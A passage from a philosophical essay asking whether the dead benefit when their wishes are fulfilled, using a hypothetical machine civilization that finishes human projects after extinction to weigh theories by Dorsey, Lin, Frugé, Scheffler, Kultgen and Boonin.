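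Bostrom also argues from physics against giving special weight to a person's most recent desire. According to special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and so about which of her desires is the latest so far. Someone could then escape his obligations to her by travelling in a fast enough spaceship. But all observers agree on the order of events within one person's life. Once she is dead and the news has had time to reach them, they also agree on which wish was her last. The argument therefore gives a successor no reason to ignore the last wishes of the dead.

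### When the benefit would occur

Suppose an astronomer benefits from a catalogue that the machines finish ten thousand years after the last human death. Dale Dorsey, like Pitcher and Feinberg, holds that she benefits during her life, while she has the desire. His reason is that nothing can be good for a person at a time when she lacks the relevant desire.

Choo objects, citing Eden Lin's principle that nobody receives a benefit until all the necessary conditions for it have been met. An academic whose university will approve her tenure next month doesn't have tenure today. Bruckner instead compares satisfied desires to killings. A shooting is a killing only if the victim dies, which may happen much later. Choo replies that if future facts were enough, a woman's desire in 2025 to become pregnant in 2026 could already have been satisfied in 1999, before she had it. Dorsey can answer this because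 his constraint rules out 1999 by requiring her to have the desire at the time of the benefit. It is harder to say whether benefits are more like killings or tenure, and neither example is about well-being.

Baber holds that people benefit at the time the thing they wanted comes about. The astronomer would then benefit ten thousand years after her death, which violates the Existence Requirement. Baber's view also has trouble with desires about the past. Heathwood's example is Fabienne, who has just become a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers and wants them to have won the 2018 World Series, which they lost. On Baber's view, the loss was bad for Fabienne in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

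Lin avoids this result by dating the benefit or harm to the desire or its object, whichever comes later. Fabienne's misfortune then begins when she becomes a fan, but the astronomer still benefits only when the machines make the last entry. Lin also offers a version that includes the Existence Requirement, under which the astronomer never benefits.

Duncan Purves proposes that the astronomer would benefit at a time made up of the years when she had her wish and the moment of completion, but not at either part alone. He compares this to a class that meets on Mondays and Fridays, which takes place at a time with a gap in it. Choo finds this puzzling, since part of the class does take place on Monday. The view is also in tension with the Existence Requirement, because the astronomer doesn't exist for all of that time.

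Choo combines Dorsey's constraint with Lin's principle. The astronomer has the desire only before her death, and the catalogue is complete only after it, so there is no time when both principles allow her to benefit. He also rejects undated benefits, since it would be odd for a benefit to have no date when the desire and its object both have one. He concludes that desire theorists should deny posthumous benefit altogether. His argument needs both principles, but Dorsey and Lin each reject the other's.

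In *Value After Death*, Frugé (2022) argues that people can gain well-being after they die. On his view, having well-being at a time requires only that the person was alive at some earlier time. He imagines Joan, a physicist who becomes too ill to continue her life's work. Her student Albert secretly solves half of her remaining problems before she dies and the rest soon afterwards. Frugé thinks it would be arbitrary to say that Joan benefits when Albert solves the first half but not when he solves the second. He also thinks it would be wrong to move the benefit of the second half back into her lifetime. The example counts against anyone who uses one rule to date benefits before death and another after it. Dorsey uses the same rule throughout, and can date the benefit of both halves to the years when Joan wanted the answers.

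Frugé's other argument is about death itself. A woman dies at eighty with a lifetime total of 90 units of well-being. With a cure, she would have lived to a hundred and reached 130. Frugé argues that if people keep no well-being after death, then once she would have died anyway, she has none in either case, just as two cups are both empty after their water evaporates. Her death would then no longer be bad for her. But we can say that one cup held more water than the other without supposing that either still holds any. Frugé replies that the value must still matter for her now, but it isn't clear why it must. Even if he is right, the dead would keep the value of their past lives in all three futures, so only his claim that they can gain new value could favour the faithful successor.

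To explain how well-being could continue to change after a person dies, Frugé suggests that it may be something the person creates, like a piece of music. A composer might write a rule that turns five hundred years of city temperatures into notes and die as she finishes the rule, and the piece would keep growing without her. The comparison fits a catalogue that machines continue, but it is less convincing as an account of how well the astronomer's life goes, since a piece of music is separate from its composer in a way that a person's well-being is not separate from the person.

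| View | When the astronomer benefits from a catalogue finished ten thousand years after extinction |
|---|---|
| Concurrentism | Never |
| Dorsey | During her life, while she has the wish |
| Baber | When the machines finish it |
| Purves | At her years of wanting it and the moment of completion, taken together |
| Lin, simple version | When the machines finish it |
| Lin, with the Existence Requirement | Never |
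| Choo | Never |
| Frugé | When the machines finish it, and she keeps the benefit afterwards |

On the views of Baber and Frugé, and on the simple version of Lin's, the benefit to the astronomer comes after her death, so a sum of her well-being that stopped at her death would omit it. If any of these views is correct, the totals compared under the Strong Pareto axiom must include everything good or bad for her at any time, even long after the last human has died.

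## What people want from the time after them, and what a machine could deliver

A star catalogue is a convenient example because it can be finished even if nobody uses it. Much of what people hope will happen after their deaths depends on there being other people to read their books, continue their families or be cured by their medical research. A machine civilization that feels nothing can't supply those people. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that we depend on the people who come after us much more than we realise. If he is right, a successor would have to replace them as well as finish our work.

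### Doomsday and infertility

In two lectures titled *The Afterlife* (2012), later published in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks us to imagine living a normal life span while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after our deaths. He thinks few of us would be indifferent to the news, even though the asteroid would not shorten our lives and we would never experience the collision. So we must care about things besides our own experiences.

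This supports the claim that people have wishes about what happens after they die, but a hedonist can accept that claim and still deny that fulfilling the wishes benefits the dead.

Scheffler then asks which activities would still seem worth doing. Cancer research looks vulnerable because a cure may be a long way off and because its value lies in helping many people over a long period. At least one of these reasons also applies to much other science, to political reform and to much building. Artists would lose their future audiences, and people who work to keep a tradition or a nation going would know they would fail.

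The asteroid is horrifying partly because it kills everyone we love. To remove this factor, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody dies early, but humanity is dying out. The last generation in the three futures is in nearly the same position. Scheffler expects that people in this situation would lose confidence in many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and stop caring about them. He calls this the *afterlife conjecture*. He suspects that even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might lose some of its appeal, though relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever.

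Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and no government treats this as an emergency, yet we would regard it as a catastrophe if no new people were going to be born. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He means that our ability to find things worthwhile depends more on their survival than on ours, not that we would work harder to secure it.

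The astronomers are equally confident about the future in all three scenarios, because none of them knows which one is coming. But Scheffler also considers a drug that would make people in the infertile world falsely believe that humanity would continue. He thinks we would not expect the drug to make their activities valuable again. We therefore seem to believe that the value of what we do depends on whether later people actually exist. Scheffler allows that this belief could be mistaken, and he is less sure of it for intellectual work than for cancer research. If it is correct, what happens after the last death could affect whether the astronomers' work was worth doing. The faithful successor could then help make their work worthwhile, if machines can stand in for people.

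### Objections to the conjecture

Perhaps the cancer researchers would stop simply because nobody pursues a goal that can't be reached. Scheffler replies that this overlooks the remarkable fact that people happily pursue goals they expect others to reach only after their own deaths. That is true, but the objection still explains many of his examples more simply. It also implies that if an astronomer would stop work only because nobody would ever finish the catalogue, she should resume on learning that a faithful successor would finish it. A cancer researcher would still have no reason to resume, since the machines would have no patients to treat.

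Another objection is that people in the infertile world are just disappointed, having grown up expecting humanity to go on. Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would be any better off, and thinks they might lack confidence from the start. A more cynical objection is that the last people would mainly worry about who would look after them when they were old. Scheffler replies by supposing that preprogrammed robots would keep them comfortable, and finds it incredible that people cared for in this way would face the end of humanity calmly. His reply leaves open whether machines that continued their work would console them.

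Scheffler has more trouble with Alvy Singer, the nine-year-old in the film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Humanity will end eventually, yet hardly anyone finds that this spoils the present. Scheffler says we need humanity to last for a healthy and indefinitely long time after us, but he is not sure we have a reason for drawing the line there. He speculates that we don't know how to think about billions of years. That may explain why an early end troubles us more than a late one, but it does little to justify the difference. If we could grasp such long periods, we might find the early end less troubling, or the late one more so.

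Critics also disagree about what we would lose. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning might survive both scenarios. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, accepts that we have reason to care so much about humanity's future, but thinks this reason comes from our attachment to it rather than our contributions to it. The difference matters because machines can build on an astronomer's contribution, but they can't help her if she needed humanity to have a future.

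### Four reasons to care, and a non-human heir

Scheffler's second book on the subject, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), gives four kinds of reason for wanting people to exist and flourish after us. Meijers and Wolters list them as reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2020).

Reasons of interest arise because many of our activities get their value from extending into the future. Greaves, in *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, finds it somewhat grotesque to care about quadrillions of possible people because their existence makes one feel better about one's own life. Scheffler rejects that reading, saying that we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves answers that the interest then gives us no independent reason to care about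 them. She also questions whether our lives are more valuable if future generations exist, and suggests that we might do better to appreciate what is valuable here and now. If she is right, the last astronomers may have lost less than Scheffler supposes, and a successor would have less to make up for.

A faithful successor could serve some reasons of interest, since an astronomer's measurements would still contribute to later research, but it serves reasons of love and reciprocity less well. Reasons of love come from loving humanity and wanting the chain of human generations to continue. Crocker (2021) argues that we would and should care about later generations even if they were causally connected to us in very unfamiliar ways. This loosens the requirement on how our successors come about, but it doesn't address the problem that the machines feel nothing. Reasons of reciprocity rest on mutual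 dependence, since future people need us and the value of our activities depends on them. The machines would need human builders, but they can't gain anything from the arrangement.

Reasons of valuation concern the things we value that would disappear with us. Greaves quotes some of Scheffler's examples, which include beautiful singing, hilarious jokes and gestures of kindness. Machines could preserve every recording and joke book, but nobody would enjoy them. According to the reading notes *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks doomsday dismays us more because the human practice of valuing things would be lost than because particular valuable projects would be destroyed. A faithful successor would save projects, so on her view most of the loss would remain.

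Scheffler considers non-human heirs in a footnote to his first lecture. He thinks we might take some consolation if a new species of non-human *persons* appeared as humanity died out, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. He doubts that their arrival would seem as good to us as our own survival. A civilization that feels nothing is a weaker candidate for an heir than the species he had in mind, and it may not contain any persons.

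### What surveys have asked

Scheffler admits that he is guessing how people would react. By "we" he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, however many people that is. Psychologists have since asked people how bad extinction would be, but their questions do not quite test his argument.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Choosing the latter implies that extinction is uniquely bad, far worse than a disaster people could recover from.

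In a British sample of 1,251 people, divided among five versions of the question, only 23% of those given the basic version chose the last two. The figure was 19% in an American sample of 855. In a version that replaced death with sterility, much as in James's novel, the proportion rose to 47% in Britain and 29% in America, though the American increase was not statistically significant. When participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences, the figures were 50% in Britain and 39% in America.

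So even when nobody dies early, fewer than half of the participants thought the step to complete sterility was the bigger one. This counts against the idea that everyone immediately sees how much we would lose with the last generation. It is weaker evidence against Scheffler, because he holds that we take future people for granted and so overlook how much we depend on them, and the reminder about the long term did change people's answers. The participants also judged only how bad the outcomes were, not whether people would still be motivated in their daily lives.

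The quality of the future made the biggest difference. In another version, survivors had a very long future without war, crime or depression, and 77% of the British participants and 67% of the Americans found extinction uniquely bad. This version also included the statement that after extinction "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever." A faithful machine successor could keep the knowledge and much of the culture after the people were gone, but we can't tell from the answers how much each loss mattered to participants.

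Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct within the next hundred years, "such that no human being will ever live anymore." In the first American sample, 69% of 185 participants said it would be bad, as did 70% of 143 Chinese participants and 66% of 251 participants in a second American sample. Between 21% and 27% said neither. Most participants imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, but on average they considered extinction bad even without suffering.

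The first American group also rated possible reasons for thinking extinction bad. Among those they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. The loss of progress is the survey item most relevant to the faithful successor, which would at least preserve what people had discovered and built. But "progress" might also mean that people's lives keep getting better, which the machines would not preserve.

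The second American sample ranked reducing extinction risk sixth out of eight social priorities, behind healthcare and homelessness but ahead of transport. Scheffler can accept this too, because he claims only that we depend on humanity's survival, not that we are especially motivated to secure it.

In a nationally representative American survey, 63% of respondents in 2023 supported banning AI smarter than humans (Anthis and Ladak 2024). A machine civilization able to finish our projects would presumably fall under such a ban. But people who want a ban now may fear for their jobs or their safety, and those fears would no longer apply once everyone had died. None of these surveys asks people to compare extinction that leaves nothing behind with extinction followed by machines that carry out human wishes. A useful question would keep the deaths the same and vary only what the machines did afterwards.

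### What it takes to satisfy a wish

Without such a survey, we can still sort wishes by what would satisfy them. Some, like the townspeople's wish for a standing cathedral, require only that the world be a certain way. A mathematician who wants a conjecture settled gets her wish if the machines produce a correct proof. But not all such wishes give a reason to prefer the faithful successor. Someone who wants a forest to survive may get that wish just as well in the plain ending, where nobody is left to cut it down.

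It is also easy to mistake what a wish is for. Suppose we told the mathematician that the proof would exist but that nobody would ever read it. If she lost interest, then she had wanted people to know the answer. Scheffler argues that cancer research is vulnerable because its goal is too far off and because its value lies in benefits to people. A faithful successor solves the first problem but not the second. Portmore's Dr Smith, whose cure for Alzheimer's disease was lost, would gain nothing if machines rediscovered it after the last patient had died.

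Other wishes require conscious beings. The poets wanted their poems to move somebody, many people wanted happy grandchildren, and nearly everyone may have wanted humanity to survive. A successor could try to grant the last two by raising children from stored embryos, but then humanity would not be extinct, and this would be a different future from the one under discussion.

Wishes to be remembered, understood or honoured are harder to classify. If a man only wants a record of his name to survive, an archive or a carved stone is enough. Scheffler thinks people usually want more than this. When friends survive and remember us, we can imagine having a place among them, and the future seems "like a party one had to leave early." An archive with nobody to consult it doesn't offer such a place.

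Whether a machine could satisfy someone's wish to be understood depends on what they hoped would be understood. A machine might explain every step of a proof and correct its errors, and many mathematicians would probably be content with that, whether or not it counts as real understanding. But a poet who wrote about losing her husband could reasonably want a reader who knows what grief is like.

Honouring someone seems to involve valuing them or what they did. On Scheffler's account, valuing something normally includes believing that it is valuable, being liable to feel various emotions about it, experiencing those emotions as deserved, and treating facts about it as reasons for action. A machine without feelings could have the belief and act on the reasons, if it can have beliefs at all, but it would lack the emotions. The word "normally" leaves a little room for valuing without emotions,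 but on this account the machine would mostly preserve what people valued without itself valuing it. It could still fulfil a wish that only requires someone to carry out an instruction, just as an executor who never liked the dead man can distribute his estate correctly.

Finally, some people would not want a machine heir. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a New York symposium about building an AI worthy of replacing us, where the former congressman Brad Carson objected that AI could just be a tool for human flourishing. The organizer, Dan Faggella, told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. A faithful successor could respect a poet's request that no machine touch her manuscripts, but it could respect a wish that no machine civilization follow humanity only by shutting itself down, whereas extinction without a successor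 would satisfy that wish completely.

### Wishes that pass both tests

Machines may satisfy a person's wish without benefiting her if, as Parfit held, only desires about one's own life count. The table shows which wishes of the last generation machines could satisfy and which are about the person's own life. A project counts as part of someone's life if she worked on it.

| Wish | About the wisher's own life? | Can the faithful successor satisfy it? |
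|---|---|---|
| An astronomer wants her measurements to lead to a finished catalogue | Yes | Yes |
| A baker who never worked on the catalogue wants it finished | No | Yes |
| A mason wants the cathedral he spent his life repairing to stand | Yes | Yes |
| A visitor who once admired the cathedral wants it to stand | No | Yes |
| A poet wants her poems to move readers | Yes | No |
| A man wants his name to stay on record | Yes | Yes |
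| A man wants people to remember him fondly | Yes | No |
| A couple want their future grandchildren to be happy | No, if they are like Parfit's exile and the avalanche | No |
| A woman wants humanity to survive | No | No |
| A man wants no machines to inherit the earth | No | No |

Few wishes pass both tests. Many of the things we want for our own lives, such as to be loved, to be good parents or to be read, depend on other people existing. The wishes that don't depend on anyone else tend to be about the world, and most people who hold them have done nothing to fulfil them. The exceptions are mainly people who built, recorded or proved things, and people with simple requests about their names or their remains.

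A nurse who devoted her life to her patients therefore gets little from the faithful successor. But she also had less to lose in the plain ending than the astronomer, who died before her work produced a result, because the nurse's patients recovered while she was alive to see it.

Parfit's restriction removes some objections to the successor as well as some benefits. If a man merely dislikes the thought of machines inheriting the earth, his wish is not about his own life, so frustrating it does not make his life worse. This helps to meet the Strong Pareto axiom's condition that nobody loses. But the restriction doesn't remove the objection of a woman who spent forty years campaigning against machine heirs. Her campaign was her life's work, just as the catalogue was the astronomer's, so if the machines make the catalogue a success, they also make her campaign a failure.

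The clearest case of a wish that passes both tests may be something as small as the last person's wish to have her ashes scattered at sea. Everyone else in her generation can ask a survivor to do this, but she has nobody to ask, and her body will stay where it is unless a machine does it.

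## How much can wishes fulfilled after death add up to?

The machines can scatter the last woman's ashes in an afternoon, but many other wishes are for something that continues, such as a cathedral that stays standing or fresh flowers on a grave every spring. If each further year of flowers benefits the dead a little, the total benefit might become enormous over a million years. If the total always stays tiny, the fifth step of the argument for the faithful successor fails, because the difference between the futures would hardly matter to anyone who ever lived. Opponents of the idea of posthumous benefit have argued that we can't give a believable account of how large the benefit is.

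### Van Gogh's fame

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, discusses Vincent van Gogh, Emily Dickinson, Emily Brontë, the singer Nick Drake and the novelist John Kennedy Toole. They had rather unfortunate lives, full of loneliness and illness, and they despaired because almost nobody appreciated their work. After their deaths they became hugely successful. Bramble argues that if this success had been good for them, their lives would not have been so unfortunate. But their lives were unfortunate, so he concludes that nothing after death can benefit anyone.

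The argument has a gap, because a bad life can contain a moderate good and still be bad. Bramble admits in a footnote that posthumous benefits might exist but always be slight, though he can't think of a principled reason why they would be. Aristotle needed such a reason too, since he held that later events can't make a happy person unhappy. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, agrees with Bramble's conclusion but notes another gap. The artists may mainly have wanted success while they were alive, which posthumous fame couldn't give them.

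Ben-Porath, in *Eudaimonia and Kleos*, has the opposite reaction to the same painter. He imagines Van Fogh, who was as miserable as Van Gogh and whom everyone forgot, but who ate one more piece of pie. If fame after death is worth nothing, we should prefer Van Fogh's life. Ben-Porath finds this hard to accept. But choosing Van Gogh's life only commits someone to thinking that fame is worth more than a piece of pie, so its value could still be small. Both reactions could be correct if posthumous benefits are real but modest. It is then hard to explain why the total would stay modest if the benefits kept accumulating.

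### Rosa and the cult

Kultgen's main case is about harms that recur after death. In it, Rosa achieves all her goals and dies contented at a hundred. Her only wish about the time after her death, and not a very strong one, is that whenever people speak of her, they say only good things. Nearly everyone soon forgets her, but her neighbours believe she was the Antichrist and found a cult whose members speak ill of her every day for thousands of years.

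If frustrating a dead person's wish harms her, each day of the cult's slander harms Rosa a little. Kultgen assumes that harms add up, and that a person whose total well-being is far enough below zero has had a life not worth living. It follows that enough slander would make Rosa's life not worth living, even though it was as good as anyone could hope for while she lived it. Kultgen calls this Posthumous Repugnancy, after Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with very good lives. He thinks we should avoid it by rejecting the idea that people can be harmed after death.

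Kultgen argues that placing the harm within Rosa's life, as Pitcher and Feinberg's view does, changes only the date of the disaster. On that view her life was never as good as it looked, but it would then stop being worth living at the moment she formed her mild wish, which is no easier to believe.

A better objection is that the cult can frustrate Rosa's wish only once. If I want a package by three o'clock today, I have one chance to get what I want. Kultgen answers with the case of Michael and Dwight, who for five years want equally strongly for their partners to be faithful. Michael's partner kisses someone else once. Dwight's partner cheats fifty times during a long affair. Neither man ever finds out or feels any effect. If unfelt harm exists at all, Dwight surely suffers more of it. We could say that the affair frustrated his wish fifty times, frustrated it once but to a greater degree,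 or frustrated many similar wishes. Kultgen argues that we can apply any of these explanations to Rosa.

The explanation in terms of degree may not carry over so easily, because a wish can't be more than completely frustrated. Suppose the degree depends on the share of the relevant period or occasions that goes against the person's wish. Dwight's partner was unfaithful on perhaps fifty days out of about 1,800, and Michael's on one, so Dwight is worse off. Everyone who mentions Rosa speaks ill of her, so her wish is already completely frustrated after a year, and another thousand years make it no worse. As the wish was weak, the harm is small. Oddly, this view implies that if one person insulted Rosa and nobody ever mentioned her again, that would be as bad for her as the whole history of the cult. But this is easier to accept than the claim that her life was not worth living.

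### Accepting the result

Many philosophers have come to accept Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, but Kultgen thinks they have less reason to accept Posthumous Repugnancy, because Parfit's conclusion follows from claims that are very hard to deny, such as that "better than" is transitive. To avoid Posthumous Repugnancy, we need only deny that the dead can be worse off, which many people deny anyway.

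He also argues that nobody could reasonably fear such a fate. Will has had a wonderful life, knows it, and has a couple of hours left. It would be silly for him to worry that small harms after his death might make his life not worth living, although a thirty-year-old with seventy years ahead of her could reasonably worry about what those years will bring. Kultgen imagines warning Rosa about the cult on her thirtieth birthday and telling her she could escape by killing herself now, and it seems absurd for her to give up seventy excellent years for this reason.

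The suicide case is slightly odd, because dying young would not obviously stop the neighbours from slandering Rosa. She would do better to stop caring what they say. If she gave up her wish, Asker's principle would give us no reason to think that the cult harms her. But this helps Kultgen's argument, since it is hard to believe that giving up a mild wish could make a life worth living when it otherwise would not be.

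However, denying that people can be harmed after death doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a million strangers in a remote country each slander Rosa once a day from her thirtieth birthday until her death, and she never finds out. That makes more than 25 billion slanders, far more than a small cult could manage in several thousand years. Someone who thinks that each one harms her a little, and that the harms add up, has to conclude that her life was not worth living, even if nothing can harm her once she is dead. A hedonist can deny that the slander does harm in either case. Anyone who agrees with Nagel that secret betrayal harms a living man needs some limit on how unfelt harms add up, and can then apply the same limit to the dead.

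### Limits on the total

One proposed limit is *lexical priority*, the view that no amount of harm after death can outweigh the good of the life a person lived. Parfit similarly ranked a short superb life above an endless drab one. Kultgen objects that three seconds of ecstasy followed by death would then be better than twenty drab but pleasant years. Under lexical priority, the slightest discomfort during life would also be worse for a person than an endless series of the worst posthumous harms, so executors could ignore a will to spare themselves some paperwork. Feinberg and Nagel thought that slander and betrayal were serious misfortunes, so lexical priority gives up most of what they were defending.

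Even if experienced welfare had lexical priority over wishes fulfilled after death, extinction with a successor that carries out humanity's wishes would still be better than extinction without one, because a trivial benefit is enough to break a tie. But the benefit would be too small to justify even a minute's inconvenience to the people who built the machines.

Another way to avoid the conclusion is to say that harms before and after death have no common scale. Kultgen replies that posthumous harms would still add up among themselves, and might make a life not worth living. This is his weakest reply, because without a common scale no amount of slander could outweigh Rosa's hundred good years. But the proposal has another problem. If her good years can't outweigh the slander either, we can't say that her life was worth living overall, and it plainly was.

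The remaining possibilities are that repeated harms count for less and less, or that they stop counting at some limit. Kultgen asks why they would, given that death fixes both the content and the strength of the wish. He imagines a travelling salesman who moves to a new region every three months for thirty years. An old schoolmate secretly follows him and slanders him in all of the regions, about 120. It would be strange if the slander harmed the salesman less in the last region than in the first, or if it stopped harming him after the fortieth.

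This is a good objection to a limit that depends only on counting, but the salesman's case differs from Rosa's. In each region he makes new friends whose good opinion he wants, so each slander damages something new. When the cult meets for the ten-thousandth time, its members already think Rosa is the Antichrist, so they can do little more damage to her reputation. The value of an event often depends on what has already happened. For example, a fortieth absence harms an attendance record much less than the first did.

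### Boonin's scale

David Boonin also considered and rejected lexical priority and incommensurability. According to Kultgen, he proposes that any harm, felt or unfelt, is bad for a person in proportion to how strongly she wants to avoid it. If she wants to avoid a secret betrayal twice as much as a week of toothache, the betrayal is twice as bad for her.

On this scale, posthumous benefits can be substantial. Timmerman describes Boonin's opening example, the painter Clyfford Still, who worked for most of his life to have his art either kept together in one museum or locked away from the public forever. He got a museum for roughly 2,400 works about thirty years after he died. If Still would have accepted several years of illness in exchange for the museum, then it was worth as much to him as avoiding that illness.

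Chan finds Boonin's remarks about weight too brief to settle larger questions, such as how much reparations for slavery might matter to the enslaved people themselves. Kultgen says that the scale can't help with Rosa, because he has already measured each harm by the strength of her wish. That is true if we ask her about one slander and multiply, but we could instead ask whether she would rather have a tiny cult slander her for thousands of years or have toothache for a month. If she would choose the cult, then the entire series of slanders is less bad for her than the toothache. We don't have to find the slander at which the harm stops, because her preferences limit the total. If she would honestly prefer decades of misery to the cult, then her wish not to be slandered was strong all along.

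This is probably the best answer to Kultgen, but it relies on people having sensible preferences about very long periods, which Scheffler gave some reason to doubt.

### A weak wish honoured for a million years

Kultgen's argument can also be reversed. Suppose Marta had a wretched life. She mildly wished to have her name read aloud at her grave once a year, and didn't care whether a person or a machine did it. The faithful successor does this for a million years. How good does that make her life?

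Suppose an excellent life is worth 100 units, Marta's life without the readings is worth −50, and the first reading is worth 0.001. These numbers are invented.

| Rule for adding the readings | Benefit after 1,000 years | Benefit after 1,000,000 years | Marta's total after 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition: every reading is worth 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Slowly diminishing weight: reading number n is worth 0.001/√n | 0.06 | 2 | −48 |
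| Quickly diminishing weight: reading number n is worth 0.001/n | 0.007 | 0.014 | −49.99 |
| Simple addition with a cap of 10 | 1 | 10 | −40 |

Under simple addition, the readings eventually outweigh everything that happened to Marta while she was alive. Her life breaks even after 50,000 years, and after 150,000 it is as good as an excellent one. The two kinds of diminishing weight make the machine's contribution small or negligible. With the cap, the contribution is moderate and makes up for a fifth of her misery, though this depends on where we set the cap. A cap of 150 would let the machine make her life as good as an excellent one.

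The value of wishes fulfilled after death can't simply be added up, because hardly anyone would choose Marta's life for the sake of the readings, however long they went on. On Boonin's scale, Marta might rate all the readings together as equal to one less day of misery.

Simple addition also depends on how we count. If Marta had set no timetable, a machine that read her name once a second would pass 50,000 readings in less than fourteen hours. Stemplowska explains part of what is wrong with this in *Duties to the Dead*, where she argues that justice requires us to care about people's preferences, including those of the dead, but that fulfilling a preference must not make a mockery of the value the preference expresses. Suppose someone wants to be a master judge of how many people are in a seminar room, and guesses 100 when there are 11. Bringing in another 89 people would make her guess correct,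 but it would not make her a good judge. Similarly, a voice repeating Marta's name 31 million times a year has little to do with whatever she valued about being named at her grave.

Wishes for something to happen once don't have this problem. Suppose the finished catalogue is worth 5 units to an astronomer whose life was otherwise worth 60. The machines finish it once, so every rule in the table puts her total at 65, however long the machines run afterward. The astronomers' claim to have benefited is therefore more secure than Marta's, even if she wanted her readings just as much as they wanted their catalogue.

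### Wishes frustrated without end

In the plain ending, nothing reads Marta's name. We could count each year without a reading as a missed benefit, which leaves her total unchanged, or as a harm of 0.001 units. If it is a harm, simple addition puts her at −1,050 after a million years, and she keeps getting worse off.

The faithful successor doesn't solve this unless it runs forever. Whenever the machines stop, an endless silence begins, and its harm eventually outweighs the benefit of any finite number of readings. Everyone who ever mildly wanted something to last forever would then have had an infinitely bad life in both futures. This is at least as hard to believe as Kultgen's conclusion about Rosa, and it is another reason to limit the total. If we cap the harm at 10 units as well as the benefit, then after a million years Marta's total is −60 in the plain ending and −40 with the faithful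 successor. The 20-unit difference is substantial, but it isn't enough to make her wretched life a good one.

By contrast, the plain ending would not frustrate Rosa's wish. She only wanted people to speak well of her whenever they spoke of her, and after extinction the cult could no longer say anything about her.

### A hundred billion dead

So far each wish has belonged to one person and competed with nobody else's. In *Posthumous Dignity of Dead Persons*, De Baets (2023) writes of a community of 100 billion dead, though he denies that we can, strictly speaking, harm or benefit them. Many of their wishes conflict. The blog post *After the Nightmare* (The Big Questions, 2012) gives a simple example. Some people died hoping their own estates would remain intact, and others died hoping the state would tax other dead people's estates.

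Rønnow-Rasmussen's utilitarian who counts past preferences in full would decide between conflicting wishes by their strength alone. Suppose the best site for a telescope is an old burial ground, and ten million of the dead had mildly wanted it left alone. If leaving it alone is worth 0.01 units to each of them, the total is 100,000 units. If a thousand astronomers would each gain 5 units from the finished catalogue, their total is 5,000. The totals favour leaving the burial ground alone by twenty to one, although each astronomer has 500 times as much at stake as each person who wanted that. A rule that gave priority to the largest individual stake would choose the telescope.

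Chan discusses a real conflict between the dead and the living. In the late eighteenth century, the overflowing cemeteries of Paris encroached on the property of the living, so the city moved the bones to the Catacombs, where tourists now look at them. The dead would probably have objected, but the living clearly benefited. After human extinction, nobody would need the land to live on, so the wishes of the dead would conflict only with each other.

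To add the wishes up, we also have to compare their strength across people. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* treats this as an open question, along with whether to weigh the sides of a moral disagreement by their power or by their numbers. The last generation would have all the power over a successor, since they would write its instructions, but earlier generations would outnumber them. *Dead People and the All‐Affected Principle* argues that dead people have a claim to be included in democratic decisions, and considers institutions that might give them a vote. But most of the hundred billion dead left no record of what they wanted, so the successor would have to guess how they would have voted.

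The conflicts may still matter less than their number suggests. When two people want opposite things equally strongly, their wishes roughly cancel out in any future, so the successor adds little whichever wish it fulfils. Parfit's restriction to desires about one's own life would also exclude the wish to tax other people's estates. Stemplowska thinks justice gives us no reason to advance racist projects, and she is willing to set aside preferences that are merely products of injustice. The remaining wishes would include many that nobody else had any reason to oppose, such as Marta's.

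### The wish to go on living

The last generation in the three futures dies of old age, but many of the hundred billion died young, and most of them would have wanted to live longer. Could a successor make this up to them by fulfilling their other wishes?

Heathwood quotes a paper in which Todd Karhu takes it as obvious that we can't compensate a person who has been killed. If the dead can benefit, this is no longer obvious. Stemplowska distinguishes a narrow view, on which mitigating an injustice requires something like directly putting it right, from a permissive view, on which improving the victim's overall position is enough. In one of her examples, a thief takes a novelist's manuscript from the publisher. Returning it after the novelist has died removes the barrier to publication, just as it would have during her life. The theft took away her chance of becoming a published novelist,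 and the return of the manuscript restores it.

A murdered astronomer loses nights at the telescope and years with her friends, which the machines can't give back. On the permissive view, finishing her catalogue still improves her position somewhat. If the murder took thirty years from her, worth one unit each, and the finished catalogue is worth 5 units to her, she remains 25 units worse off than if she had lived and nobody had finished it. But simply adding up these values would make amends far too easy. At Marta's rate, a murderer could make up for the thirty years by having a machine read out his victim's name once a year for 30,000 years.

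Boonin's scale gives a more sensible answer because the result depends on whether the astronomer would have given up thirty years of life for the catalogue. Most people wouldn't, though some would die for a cause. Even if the astronomer were one of them, the murderer took away the choice, and finishing the catalogue doesn't restore it. Frugé believes we can keep gaining well-being after we die, but also accepts that the dead can no longer feel pleasure or actively pursue their own goals, "though others can still pursue them for us."

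## Past generations' sacrifices and unfinished projects, 1978 to 2025

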